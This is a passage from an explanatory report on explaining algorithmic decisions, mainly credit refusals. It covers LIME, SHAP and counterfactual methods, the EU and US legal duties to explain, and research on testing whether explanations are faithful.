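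In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

where f(z) is the complex model's output for an altered copy z, π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The penalty keeps the explanation short, at some cost in accuracy.

The loan example has only four possible applicants, so we can use them all. Suppose the applicant's own case has a weight of 1, the two cases that differ from hers in one respect have a weight of 1/4 each, and the case that differs in both has a weight of 1/16. With no penalty for complexity, the best-fitting sum is 39.6 points, plus 22 for a job and 12 for no missed payments. If all four cases have equal weight, it is 37.5 points, plus 25 and 15. The true gains from changing one thing in her application are 20 and 10. Whoever runs LIME chooses how wide the neighbourhood is, and a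 wider one includes more of the effect of the bonus.

The sum has no term for the bonus, so some predictions are wrong. The version with unequal weights gives 73.6 to someone with both advantages, whose actual score is 80, and 61.6 to someone with only a job, whose actual score is 60. If the pass mark were 61, a reader would wrongly conclude that a job alone was enough. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no simple sum that fits a complicated model, even near a single case, and suggest reporting how well the sum fits.

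LIME can still expose an obvious fault. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a program that classified messages as being about Christianity or atheism with 94% accuracy. For one message, the explanation showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting", which had nothing to do with either subject. In the training data, 99% of messages containing that word were about atheism. A developer who saw this would know that the data needed correcting, which was not apparent from the accuracy figure.

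### Shapley values

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score. One way to calculate the shares is to start with a reference applicant and switch the features to the real applicant's values one at a time. The order can affect how much each switch changes the score, so each feature's share is its average effect over all possible orders.

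For feature i out of n features, the share is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S is a set of features already switched to the real applicant's values, and |S| is the number of features in it. v(S) is the score after switching the features in S, minus the reference score. The sum covers every S that doesn't contain i. The fraction with factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

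A reference applicant with a job and a clean record scores 80. If we remove the job first, the score falls 30 points to 50, and removing the clean record then lowers it by another 10. In the other order, removing each feature lowers the score by 20. Averaged over the two orders, losing the job lowers the score by 25 points and losing the clean record lowers it by 15, which together account for the 40-point difference between the two applicants. The averages divide the lost 10-point bonus for having both equally between the job and the clean record.

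These shares are easy to misread. A job would raise the applicant's score from 40 points to 60, but its share of −25 may lead her to think that it would bring her to 65 and get her the loan. The 25 is an average of what a job adds for someone with a clean record and what it adds for someone without one, and she does not have one.

Suppose she is instead compared with a reference applicant who has a job but has also missed payments, and so scores 60. The job's share is then −20 and the payments' share is 0. Missed payments drop out of the explanation because both applicants have them. The lender would have refused the reference applicant too, so this comparison explains why she scored lower than another refused applicant, but not why either was refused.

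Lundberg and Lee showed that only Shapley values have all three of these desirable properties: the shares add up to the difference being explained, a missing feature gets no share, and a feature's share never falls when a change in the model makes its contribution larger. But these properties do not determine which reference to use. Merrick and Taly (2019) showed in *The Explanation Game* that when the reference is a group, each feature's share is the average of its shares against the individual members. Suppose half of all applicants have both a job and a clean payment record, a fifth have only a job, a fifth have only a clean record and a tenth have neither. Against this group, whose average score is 66, the refused applicant's shares are −16.5 for the job and −9.5 for the payments.

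Merrick and Taly found the same effect in a model of Lending Club loans. In a comparison with all applications, one rejected borrower's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each contributed 0.00 to the predicted risk. In a comparison with only accepted applications, they contributed 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. These contributions are small but not negligible, since the borrower's predicted risk was 0.28 and the average for accepted applicants was 0.05. Someone who saw only the first explanation might have thought that these factors played no part in the rejection.

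Correlated features create a further difficulty. Merrick and Taly imagined a removal company that hires people solely for being male, where every applicant who is good at lifting is a man. SHAP as Lundberg and Lee defined it attributes the company's decisions equally to sex and lifting ability, because knowing that someone lifts well makes it more likely that he is a man. An auditor could wrongly conclude that the company considers lifting ability. Another version of SHAP, which ignores the correlation between features when it fills in missing values, attributes nothing to lifting ability.

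### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, illustrate counterfactual explanations with the example of someone who was denied a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have received it on £45,000. They want such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. A lender can find counterfactuals by trying different inputs and doesn't have to reveal how its model works.

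Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest change that gives the desired result while everything else stays the same. For the loan applicant, a job alone gives 60 points and a clean record alone gives 50, neither of which is enough, so both must change. This explanation is more useful to her than the Shapley shares, which rank the job above the payments but don't show that she needs both. She also learns that if the lender has recorded a missed payment by mistake, correcting it won't be enough to get her the loan.

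A person cannot always act on a counterfactual. A rejected loan applicant can look for a job, but she can't undo a missed payment, and the lender may have changed its rule by the time her record is clean. A new job might also mean a new address or more debt, which could also affect a real model's decision. When several changes would work, the smallest in the lender's calculation may not be the easiest for the applicant. Rudin contrasts reducing a debt by $5,000 with finding a job that pays $500 more a week. The lender rarely knows which would be harder for a particular person, so Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several options.

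An explanation can be useful even when it names a change the person can't make. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) gives the example of an applicant who would have got credit if he had been 50 or younger. He can't become younger, but he has evidence of age discrimination for a legal case. If the lender removed every unchangeable feature from its explanations to make them more practical, it would also remove this evidence.

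### Who learns what, and who chooses the comparison

Applicants, lenders and auditors want different things from an explanation, and each form suits some of them better than others.

| Explanation of the loan refusal | What the applicant can learn | What the lender can learn | What an auditor can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scoring rule itself | The effect of any change | Whether the points and pass mark make sense | How the rule treats every possible applicant |
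| Local approximation: 22 for a job, 12 for payments | Which factor matters more near her own case | Whether the model relies on something absurd | Little, without the weights and the size of the errors |
| Shapley shares: −25 and −15, or −20 and 0 | Why her score differs from someone else's | Which factors most often separate refused from approved applicants | How much each factor contributed, if the auditor knows the reference |
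| Counterfactual: both must change | What would have led to approval | Whether refused applicants have a realistic way to qualify | Whether changing only age or sex reverses a decision |

The lender usually runs the software, so it chooses the reference or accepts the default. Suppose it knows that its records of missed payments are unreliable. It could compare the applicant with someone who has a job and missed payments, and send her an explanation that does not mention payments. Every number in the explanation would be correct, and she would have no reason to check her payment record.

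Merrick and Taly think that the person asking for the explanation should choose the reference deliberately. An explanation of why someone was refused should compare her with people who were accepted. To explain why a student's essay got a B+, they would compare it with essays that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with all the others. A lender could likewise compare a refused applicant with those who only just qualified. US credit rules permit a broader comparison, according to *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023). One sample method picks the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, including those the lender refused.

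An auditor should ask for the reference data and repeat the calculation with other groups. Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021), in *Do not explain without context*, did this for a borrower who had defaulted. Monthly income was the most important factor when they compared the borrower with all customers or with those who had repaid. When they compared the borrower with other defaulters, late payments and the use of existing credit mattered more than income, and the effect of credit use changed direction.

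The choice of data can also mislead an auditor who studies the whole model. Woźnica and colleagues slightly altered heart patients' records while keeping the distribution of each variable almost the same. A plot of the model's average prediction rose steadily with one of the variables when they used the original records, but the same model showed no such trend with the altered records. A company could do this deliberately, so an auditor needs to select the data or at least test several samples.

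### What changes with language models

Suppose the lender replaces its scoring rule with a large language model that reads the whole application. The model outputs a refusal, followed by the reason that the applicant has no stable job. It generates that reason in the same way as any other text. Lenders often cite unstable employment, so the reason would sound plausible whether or not employment affected the decision. A reason generated after the decision cannot have caused it. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the decision can depend on that text, but parts of the application that the text doesn't mention may also influence the decision.

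The lender can still test counterfactuals by editing the application, but it has to run each version many times because the same file may produce different decisions. Suppose the model refuses the original application in 90 runs out of 100, a version with a stable job in 85, and a version with both a stable job and a clean record in 10. The written reason mentioned only the job, but the job made little difference without a clean record. The edits also have to be consistent. If a file describes a stable job but still contains payslips with gaps, the model may refuse it because of the contradiction.

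Shapley values are harder to calculate for a long text. If each word of a 300-word application counts as a feature, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of words to try, and many would be ungrammatical. Software can estimate the values from a random sample of the orders in which words can be added. Grouping the words into ten topics, such as employment and payment history, reduces the number of combinations to 1,024, but whoever chooses the topics then influences the explanation.

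Interpretability research looks at the model's internal computation instead of its written reasons. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to detect whether the model's internal values contain a piece of information, such as the fact that an applicant missed a payment. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model used it. Another technique, dictionary learning, breaks the internal values down into patterns that seem to correspond to concepts. Researchers test whether a pattern affects the output by suppressing or changing it and running the model again.

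In 2026 this research can help test a specific suspicion about a single decision. A researcher might find a pattern that responds to missed payments, suppress it while the model processes the application, and see the chance of refusal fall from 90% to 30%. That would be good evidence that the pattern contributed to this refusal. Other patterns may also have contributed, and the same information may be spread across many parts of the model, so the test would not give a complete list of reasons. The label "missed payments" is also the researcher's interpretation, and the pattern may respond to debt in general.

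This work requires access to the model's internals, so it can't be done by an outside auditor with only black-box access or by a lender that rents a model from a provider that keeps its weights secret. It also takes too much computing and expert time to be practical for explaining every refused loan.

A lender can avoid much of the problem by using the language model only to read the payslips and bank statements and record whether the applicant has a stable job and whether she has missed any payments. The original scoring rule would then make the decision. The model might still misread a payslip, but the applicant could see what it had recorded, correct the mistake and work out her new score.

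## What the law requires an explanation to contain

The law narrows a lender's choice of which explanation to send, and how far it does so depends on why legislators wanted explanations. Matthew O'Shaughnessy's *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* gives an American or European example of each use. US credit law makes lenders give refused applicants specific reasons. Federal Reserve guidance known as SR 11-7 encourages banks to document and test their models, so that independent staff can mount an "effective challenge" to them. In Colorado, explanations can help insurers show that they govern their algorithms properly and do not discriminate unfairly. A draft EU directive, which never became law, would have helped people sue over harm from opaque algorithms. Idaho requires openness about the models and data behind tools that assess defendants before trial.

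The credit rule is the only one of the five that requires anyone to explain a decision to the person it affects. The others mostly call for a description of the system, which is the same for everybody. The lender in the earlier example could truthfully publish that it scores employment and payment history and lends to anyone with at least 65 points. An applicant who doesn't know what the lender has recorded about her couldn't tell from that description why she was refused. A letter saying that she was refused because she has no stable job and has missed payments would explain that decision, but not how the lender treats other applicants.

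Many laws require only a general description of how a system works. A 2019 Illinois law requires employers that use AI to evaluate video interviews to explain beforehand how the AI works and what general types of characteristics it considers. Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems, and any options for changing them, in their terms and conditions. A user may learn that viewing history matters, but not why a particular video appeared. Critics also say the duty does not match how such systems work. The Act does require a platform to give reasons when it removes someone's post.

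### Whether EU data protection law contains a right to explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions if, for example, it needs them for a contract or the person consents. The person can then give her own view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

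The words "explanation of the decision" appear only in recital 71 of the GDPR's preamble. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR therefore contained no right to explanation, and noted that legislators had removed one from the binding text during negotiations. On this view, a lender could give a refused applicant a general account of how its scoring works.

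Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman had assumed the opposite. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles thought that arguing over what to call the right distracted from the binding text. They wanted lawyers to work out what "meaningful information" requires in light of the law's aims. If the information is meant to help someone contest a decision, a general account that fits any applicant is hardly meaningful. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) eventually reasoned similarly.

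### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment

In the dispute behind the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that indicated very good credit, which made the refusal harder to understand. When the data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment, it went to court and argued that a trade secret excused it from disclosing more.

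The agency lost in court in October 2019. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough, although the agency had told CK nothing new. CK sued again, and a Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed what the agency should disclose: the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it gave CK for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the explanation. The court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

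In February 2025 the CJEU held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism behind an automated decision and its result. It based this right on the binding text, reasoning that people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The company must describe, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. This duty applies even if the system is complex.

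A company cannot meet this duty by sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, although the judgment does not use the term or require this form, and a national court could accept another. The objection to formulas also depends on how complex they are. The rule in the loan example fits in a four-line table, so a lender that sent the table with a sentence about the applicant's own position would probably have explained its decision well.

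The Vienna court had worried that a company could send an untrue explanation and nobody would notice. The CJEU dealt with part of this problem. CK can check her own data under the general right of access, and the agency must explain why its good score differed from the assessment that led to the refusal. If further checking requires trade secrets or other people's data, the company must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The judges found that an Austrian rule generally denying access that would reveal a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR.

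A company can therefore no longer refuse to explain a decision simply by claiming secrecy. But an applicant may never see the evidence that would show whether the explanation she was given is true, and has to rely on an official or judge with enough expertise to test it. She may also wait a long time. CK got this answer more than five years after she first won in court, and the national court still had to decide the dispute, as the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) notes.

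The GDPR right covers only automated decisions. Lenders might have avoided it by having an employee simply follow an outside agency's credit score, but the CJEU closed much of this gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. If a loan officer gives the score modest weight alongside an interview, the right may not apply.

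### Article 86 of the AI Act

The European Parliament added a separate right to explanation to the AI Act. Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, including those for credit scoring, hiring, school admissions and public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

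Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) conclude in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for Austria's social ministry, that the duty to explain under Article 86 of the AI Act reaches somewhat further than the GDPR. They think it covers any use of a system that could substantially influence the outcome, even if a person makes the final decision, and that an organisation using a high-risk system can't avoid the duty by claiming that it gave the system only a minor task. The recital to Article 86 refers more narrowly to decisions based predominantly on the system's output. Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, so after the SCHUFA ruling it adds less than Parliament probably expected.

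It is unclear when people can start to use Article 86. The AI Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that a last-minute amendment did not move that date. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems such as credit scoring until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the amendment did not postpone, so read on its own it already applies.

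The amendment also changed the exemption for existing systems. For a high-risk system already on the market when the high-risk chapter starts to apply, the Act now binds the operator only if the design changes significantly after that date. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, puts the cut-off at December 2027 for credit scoring and similar uses. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends in August 2030. If the exemption extends to Article 86, as its wording suggests, a lender already using a scoring system owes no explanation under the AI Act until it significantly changes the system's design after the cut-off. Until a court decides whether it does, a refused applicant has a much safer claim under the GDPR.

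### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used machine learning. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, requires a "statement of specific reasons" when a lender refuses credit. The lender can't just write that the applicant fell short of the qualifying score or failed to meet its internal standards. It must name all the principal reasons, and these must accurately describe the factors it considered, but it need not explain how each factor affected the result. The official commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

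The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces Regulation B, has changed its position on what this means for complex models. During Donald Trump's first term, it stressed the rule's "built-in flexibility" and protected one company from enforcement while the company experimented with new kinds of data. In May 2022, under Joe Biden, the CFPB announced that lenders could not excuse noncompliance by saying that their technology was too complicated or opaque to understand. It also warned that explanations from an approximate model might not be accurate enough, which casts doubt on methods such as LIME.

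Guidance like this can change with the administration, but Regulation B itself requires that reasons be specific and accurate, so a lender that relies on a lenient reading takes a risk. Notices designed to meet the 2022 standard satisfy both the strict and the lenient reading.

### One refused loan under four rules

The applicant in the loan example has no stable job and has missed payments. She scores 40 points and would need both a stable job and a clean payment record to reach 65.

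| Rule | What would probably satisfy it | What she could do next |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The lender used her employment status and payment record. With only a job she would have scored 60, with only a clean record 50, and with both 80. | Correct wrong data, ask for a human review, contest the refusal or complain to the data protection authority |
| AI Act, Article 86 (if it applies) | The scoring system produced the refusal and no employee reconsidered it. The main elements were her employment and missed payments. | Decide whether to challenge the software's score or an employee's judgment |
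| US Regulation B | The principal reasons were lack of stable employment and missed payments. | Correct an error, improve her record or look for signs of discrimination |
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Nothing, because the lender is not an online platform. | Nothing under this rule |

The American notice would be accurate, but it could still mislead the applicant about what to change, because the lender needn't tell her that either problem alone was enough for a refusal. The European explanation is more useful for planning, at least if the lender follows the CJEU's suggestion and tells her what would have changed the result. But a human reviewer who applies the lender's rule to the same facts will refuse her again, and none of these laws requires the lender to set a sensible pass mark.

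A 2016 French law gives anyone subject to an administrative decision based on an algorithm the right to ask how far the algorithm contributed, which data it processed and where the data came from. The public body must also disclose the parameters and, where appropriate, the weights it applied to that person's case. For example, someone applying for a loan from a French public agency could learn the points behind their score. The right also applies when the algorithm only assisted an official.

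### Whether having to explain changes the design

American legislators hoped that Regulation B would change lenders' conduct as well as inform applicants. A 1976 Senate report predicted that having to explain their decisions would discourage creditors from discriminating. An officer at one lender told an interviewer that the rule makes developers ask, when choosing variables, "are you comfortable telling the world that this is what you're relying on?" If this is typical, the duty to explain influences lenders' models before any applicant receives a letter, because developers leave out factors they would be embarrassed to name.

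O'Shaughnessy reports that Regulation B has made lenders more cautious with algorithms, may lead them to prefer models that people can read, and has created a market for compliance software. This is plausible, but it doesn't show how many lenders chose a simpler model because of the rule. The software could even have the opposite effect, since a lender that buys a tool to generate reasons can keep its complex model and change only the letters it sends to applicants. A useful study would compare the models that the same companies use to refuse credit with those they use for marketing, where they don't have to give reasons. It would need to account for differences in the data and in the cost of mistakes.

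Economic theory suggests that the effect could go either way. Lambin and Raizonville (2022), in *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits*, model a company that decides how explainable to make its algorithm when a regulator might audit it. The company tries to minimise

C(x) + Ψ(x, p) + (1 − p) × m × η(x) × F

where x is the algorithm's explainability and p is the probability that the algorithm behaves properly. C is the cost of making the algorithm more or less explainable than it naturally is, and Ψ is the cost of compliance, which falls as explainability rises. The last term is the expected fine. It multiplies the probability of misconduct by the probability of an audit (m), the probability that the audit detects the misconduct (η) and the size of the fine (F).

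Suppose an opaque algorithm has a 10% chance of misconduct, the regulator audits one company in five, an audit detects half of all misconduct and the fine is €10 million. The expected fine is €100,000. A readable algorithm might raise the detection rate to 90%, which on its own would increase the expected fine to €180,000 and give the company a reason to stay opaque. But a readable algorithm also makes it easier for the company to find its own faults. If that halves the chance of misconduct, the expected fine falls to €90,000, so the company is better off than with the opaque algorithm even before counting the savings on compliance.

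The regulator's response can reverse this result. A regulator that knows which algorithms are readable may audit them less, because their owners are more likely to comply, or more, because those audits are more likely to succeed. Lambin and Raizonville call auditing them more "regulatory opportunism". If the regulator audited 30% of companies with readable algorithms, the expected fine in the example would rise to €135,000, and the opaque algorithm would be the cheaper choice again. In such cases, Lambin and Raizonville suggest either a minimum standard of explainability or no audits at all.

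Their model covers audits, not letters to applicants, and they did not test it on real companies. They also assume that more explainable algorithms tend to perform worse, which Rudin disputes. Still, the model helps explain why it matters that the CJEU and the CFPB refused to accept complexity as an excuse. If a lender can be liable for failing to explain a decision, opacity protects it less, and the duty to explain works as a kind of minimum standard.

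That protection is weak if a stock phrase is enough to satisfy the law. Regulation B provides sample reasons such as "length of employment" and "limited credit experience". A lender can pick one without thinking much about its model, and the reason may still be true. Some analysts say that American refusal notices are rarely clear enough for consumers to act on. Dun & Bradstreet's statement about "equal weighting" was similarly uninformative.

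Governments use stock phrases too. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* describes how the US State Department began using AI in March 2025 to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups. The department reportedly revoked 1,400 visas in about six weeks. Officials first justified the decisions by citing a 1952 immigration law, and later by mentioning a criminal records check without further detail. The students could not tell what they were supposed to have done.

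### Individual reasons or public justification

Pamuk, a political theorist at Oxford, would object even to more specific letters. Her argument is about governments, and she mainly criticizes counterfactual explanations, which help someone get what she wants but also give the state a new way to direct her life. Pamuk imagines a child protection agency whose algorithm tells parents what they must do to keep their child, such as stop drinking, start mental health treatment or move house. The parents can't check whether the advice makes sense, and with so much at stake they can hardly ignore it. Pamuk grants that the advice increases their power to reach their goal, but insists that "empowering subjection is still subjection". Whoever selects one counterfactual from the many possible decides which sacrifice the state will ask for.

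Pamuk's second complaint is that individual explanations put the responsibility on the individual. They imply that something about the applicant caused the refusal and that the applicant should change it, while the rule stays as it is. Publishing the model's technical details doesn't solve this, she argues, because few citizens can understand them and most experts who understand them work for private companies. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale had made the related argument in 2017 that people harmed by an algorithm usually want somebody to act, and that an explanation may not bring that about.

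Pamuk proposes that governments justify the whole system to the public. Officials would explain in ordinary language what the system is for, how it distributes benefits and burdens, and why that distribution meets standards that citizens have set through politics. She applies the idea to the algorithm that set British school-leavers' exam grades in 2020. Individual appeals would have left each student arguing about her own grade, but the public protested against the system itself, and the government abandoned it for everyone.

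This argument is persuasive for the design of a system, but less so for mistakes about a person. A student would not learn from a public justification of the visa policy that the software had confused her with someone else. A majority may also accept a justification for a system that treats a minority badly, and members of the minority would then need individual reasons as evidence for a legal claim. It seems better to require both a public justification for the rule and individual reasons for its application. The argument also extends to private lenders, but voters can't remove a lender's management, so a regulator would have to demand the justification and decide whether it was good enough.

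In the loan example, a fifth of applicants have a job but have missed payments. They score 60, below the pass mark of 65, so the lender refuses 200 of them in every 1,000 applicants. Suppose a regulator required it to lend to 50 of those 200, chosen at random, and 47 repaid. The pass mark would then look too strict, because the lender was turning away many people who would have repaid. All 200 refusal letters could have met the CJEU's standard without showing this.

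## Checking whether an explanation is accurate and useful

A refusal letter can satisfy the law and still give the wrong reason for the model's decision. Reading it closely won't reveal the error, because a false reason can sound as sensible as a true one. A tester can learn more by changing the input that the explanation cites, comparing explanations across similar cases and across methods, and finding out whether the recipient can act on the explanation.

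### Changing the input that the explanation cites

The most direct test measures fidelity, or how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. The tester changes an input that the explanation cites, keeps the rest of the case fixed and runs the model again. If a model supposedly rated a patient as high-risk because of her blood pressure, a lower reading should reduce her risk score. If the score doesn't move, blood pressure on its own made no difference, and the explanation is wrong or at least incomplete. The tester should also change cited inputs together, because two faults can each be enough for a refusal, as in the loan example. The tester should then check inputs that the explanation leaves out. If changing the patient's age moves the score further than changing her blood pressure, the explanation has omitted a larger influence.

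Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ran a version of this test. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables (including one on credit approvals) and three of images. For 20 cases per network, they made copies with one input moved up or down by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. They then checked whether a feature attribution would have predicted the direction of the change, and whether it would have shown that the input mattered at all.

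SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Integrated gradients adds up a model's sensitivity to each input along a path from a reference case to the actual one. LIME and methods based on the slope of the output did much better on some of the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

### The impossibility result

Bilodeau and colleagues also proved a theorem that predicts such failures. Suppose a car insurer's model uses only annual mileage. A driver who covers 10,000 miles gets a quote of £500, and a reference driver who covers 20,000 gets £600. Because mileage is the only input, SHAP must assign it the whole difference, −£100. Two different models could produce these same quotes. In one, driving another 1,000 miles raises her quote to £510, while in the other it lowers her quote to £490 and the price rises only at higher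 mileages. The attribution is −£100 in both cases, so she can't use it to work out how a longer commute would change her premium.

The theorem covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear, as SHAP and integrated gradients are. In a complete method, the shares add up to the difference between this case and the reference data:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

Here φ₁ to φₚ are the shares of the p inputs, f(x) is the model's output for the case and E[f(X)] is its average output over the reference data. If the model's output is a sum of one curve per input, a linear method gives each input a share that depends only on that input's curve.

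Take any two ways in which the output might respond to changes in one input near the case, such as rising and falling. Someone who sees only the attribution tries to say which of the two the model follows. Specificity is the chance of recognising the first pattern correctly, and sensitivity is the chance of recognising the second, each measured on the model where the person does worst. The theorem states that

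specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin scores 0.5 on each, and always answering "rising" scores 1 on one and 0 on the other, so both methods total 1. No rule for reading the attribution can guarantee a higher total.

The proof needs two assumptions. First, the input must be able to vary around the case, and some of the reference data must lie outside the range of changes that the user cares about. Second, the class of possible models must include ones that follow either pattern within that range and vary freely outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition. A mathematician can then fix how the price behaves near the driver's own mileage and change the curve elsewhere to give the attribution any value.

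Attributions are still useful in several ways despite the theorem. The −£100 is still a correct account of why her quote differs from the reference driver's. If the model is a weighted sum of its inputs, attributions recover the effect of every change. For small enough changes in mileage, the slope of the output at her current mileage also gives the right answer. Because the theorem concerns the worst model in a flexible class, someone who knows more about the model may learn more from an attribution.

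For one family of very simple curves, Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that the attribution has the wrong sign for between a quarter and half of the models. Their experiments are consistent with this but cover only neural networks, whereas developers often use decision trees for data in tables. It is still unclear how often attributions mislead in practice.

A user who wants to know what a change would do can also query the model directly instead of relying on an attribution. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and a tester wants to know whether changing one input by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. By the paper's formula, n random trials detect this with probability 1 − 0.6ⁿ, so five trials detect it about 92% of the time, with no false alarms. Checking ten inputs together takes roughly 20,000 trials, which is too many to explain every decision, but an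 auditor with black-box access who suspects one or two inputs can easily test those.

### Similar cases and retrained models

If two files are nearly identical and the model scores them alike, their explanations should be alike too. When the explanations differ, the cause may be the explanation method, since LIME and most practical versions of SHAP rely on random samples. Running the method several times on the same file will show how much of the difference comes from random sampling.

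Two applicants with almost identical files can need different explanations, and even opposite advice, if they fall on either side of a threshold. In 2022 Hidde Fokkema, Rianne de Heide and Tim van Erven proved that an attribution method whose results change only gradually from case to case can give the wrong advice near such a threshold. When similar cases get different explanations, a tester should therefore check how the model treats those cases before concluding that the explanations are at fault.

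*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) examines a different instability, which appears when a developer retrains a model on the same data with a different random seed. If two inputs are closely correlated, such as income and debt-to-income ratio, equally accurate models may rely mainly on either one. SHAP describes each model correctly, but its ranking of the two inputs can reverse between training runs. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed this instability, and the true share is probably higher because the survey could easily miss weaker cases.

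Their proof that no ranking can avoid the problem starts with two equally good models that rely on the two inputs in opposite orders. If the ranking is faithful to each model, it has to change when one model replaces the other, so it is unstable. If it stays the same, it contradicts one of the models, unless it ranks the two inputs as tied, which leaves the ranking incomplete.

An applicant could thus receive a letter that names income as the main reason in March and debt in April, although nothing in her file had changed. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 separately trained models, which reduces such reversals to below 1%. But the average describes the whole group of models, and the applicant wants to know about the one that refused her. Auditors who use SHAP to check whether a model relies on a proxy for race face a related problem, because the answer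 may depend on which training run they examine.

### When explanation methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The data scientists worried when the methods picked different inputs as most important, ranked them differently or disagreed about whether an input had raised or lowered the result. They paid little attention to differences in the numbers, since LIME and SHAP measure different things.

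The study turns these worries into measurements. Feature agreement, for instance, is the share of the top k inputs that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = (number of inputs in both top-k lists) / k

Suppose one explanation method ranks income, debt and age highest, in that order, and another ranks debt, income and length of employment highest. The two lists share two of their three inputs, so their feature agreement is 0.67. Their rank agreement, which counts only shared inputs in the same position, is 0. Krishna and colleagues applied six such measures to six explanation methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed across different kinds of models and data.

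In one study, 24 data scientists looked at conflicting explanations and were asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. An analyst who picks a favourite after seeing the results can choose the more convenient explanation.

Two methods can disagree even when both have calculated correctly. In the first version of the car insurer's model, the slope shows that higher mileage raises the price, while SHAP gives mileage a share of −£100 because the driver covers fewer miles than the reference driver. One interviewee described a similar conflict over whether a past bankruptcy had counted for or against refusing a loan, and thought the prediction trustworthy only if it had counted for refusal. The analyst needs to work out what each method measured before discarding either result.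 Agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because SHAP and integrated gradients can agree and still share the blind spot that Bilodeau and colleagues identified. Changing the input and running the model again is a better test.

### TikTok's reasons for recommending a video

Users of a consumer app can rarely rerun its model, but they know what they have done on the app, so they can check explanations that refer to their own actions. In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) ran automated TikTok accounts, recorded everything the accounts did and compared it with the reasons TikTok gave for recommending videos. For one account that had never posted a comment, TikTok's explanations for 34% of the recommended videos included "You commented on similar videos".

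Solarova and colleagues quote this study's figure but attribute it to several accounts, while the original describes only one. A single account without comments is enough to show that the statement was false, but more accounts would be needed to estimate how often TikTok users in general see false reasons.

Mousavi and colleagues also found that explanations always included some generic reasons, such as the video's popularity in the user's country. These may well be true, but they do not explain why this particular user received the video. The researchers could not establish why the statement about comments appeared. TikTok may have held a wrong record of the account's activity, or attached the reason without checking any record. In either case, the explanation did not accurately describe the data behind the recommendation, and a user who had made no comments could not change her feed by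 commenting less.

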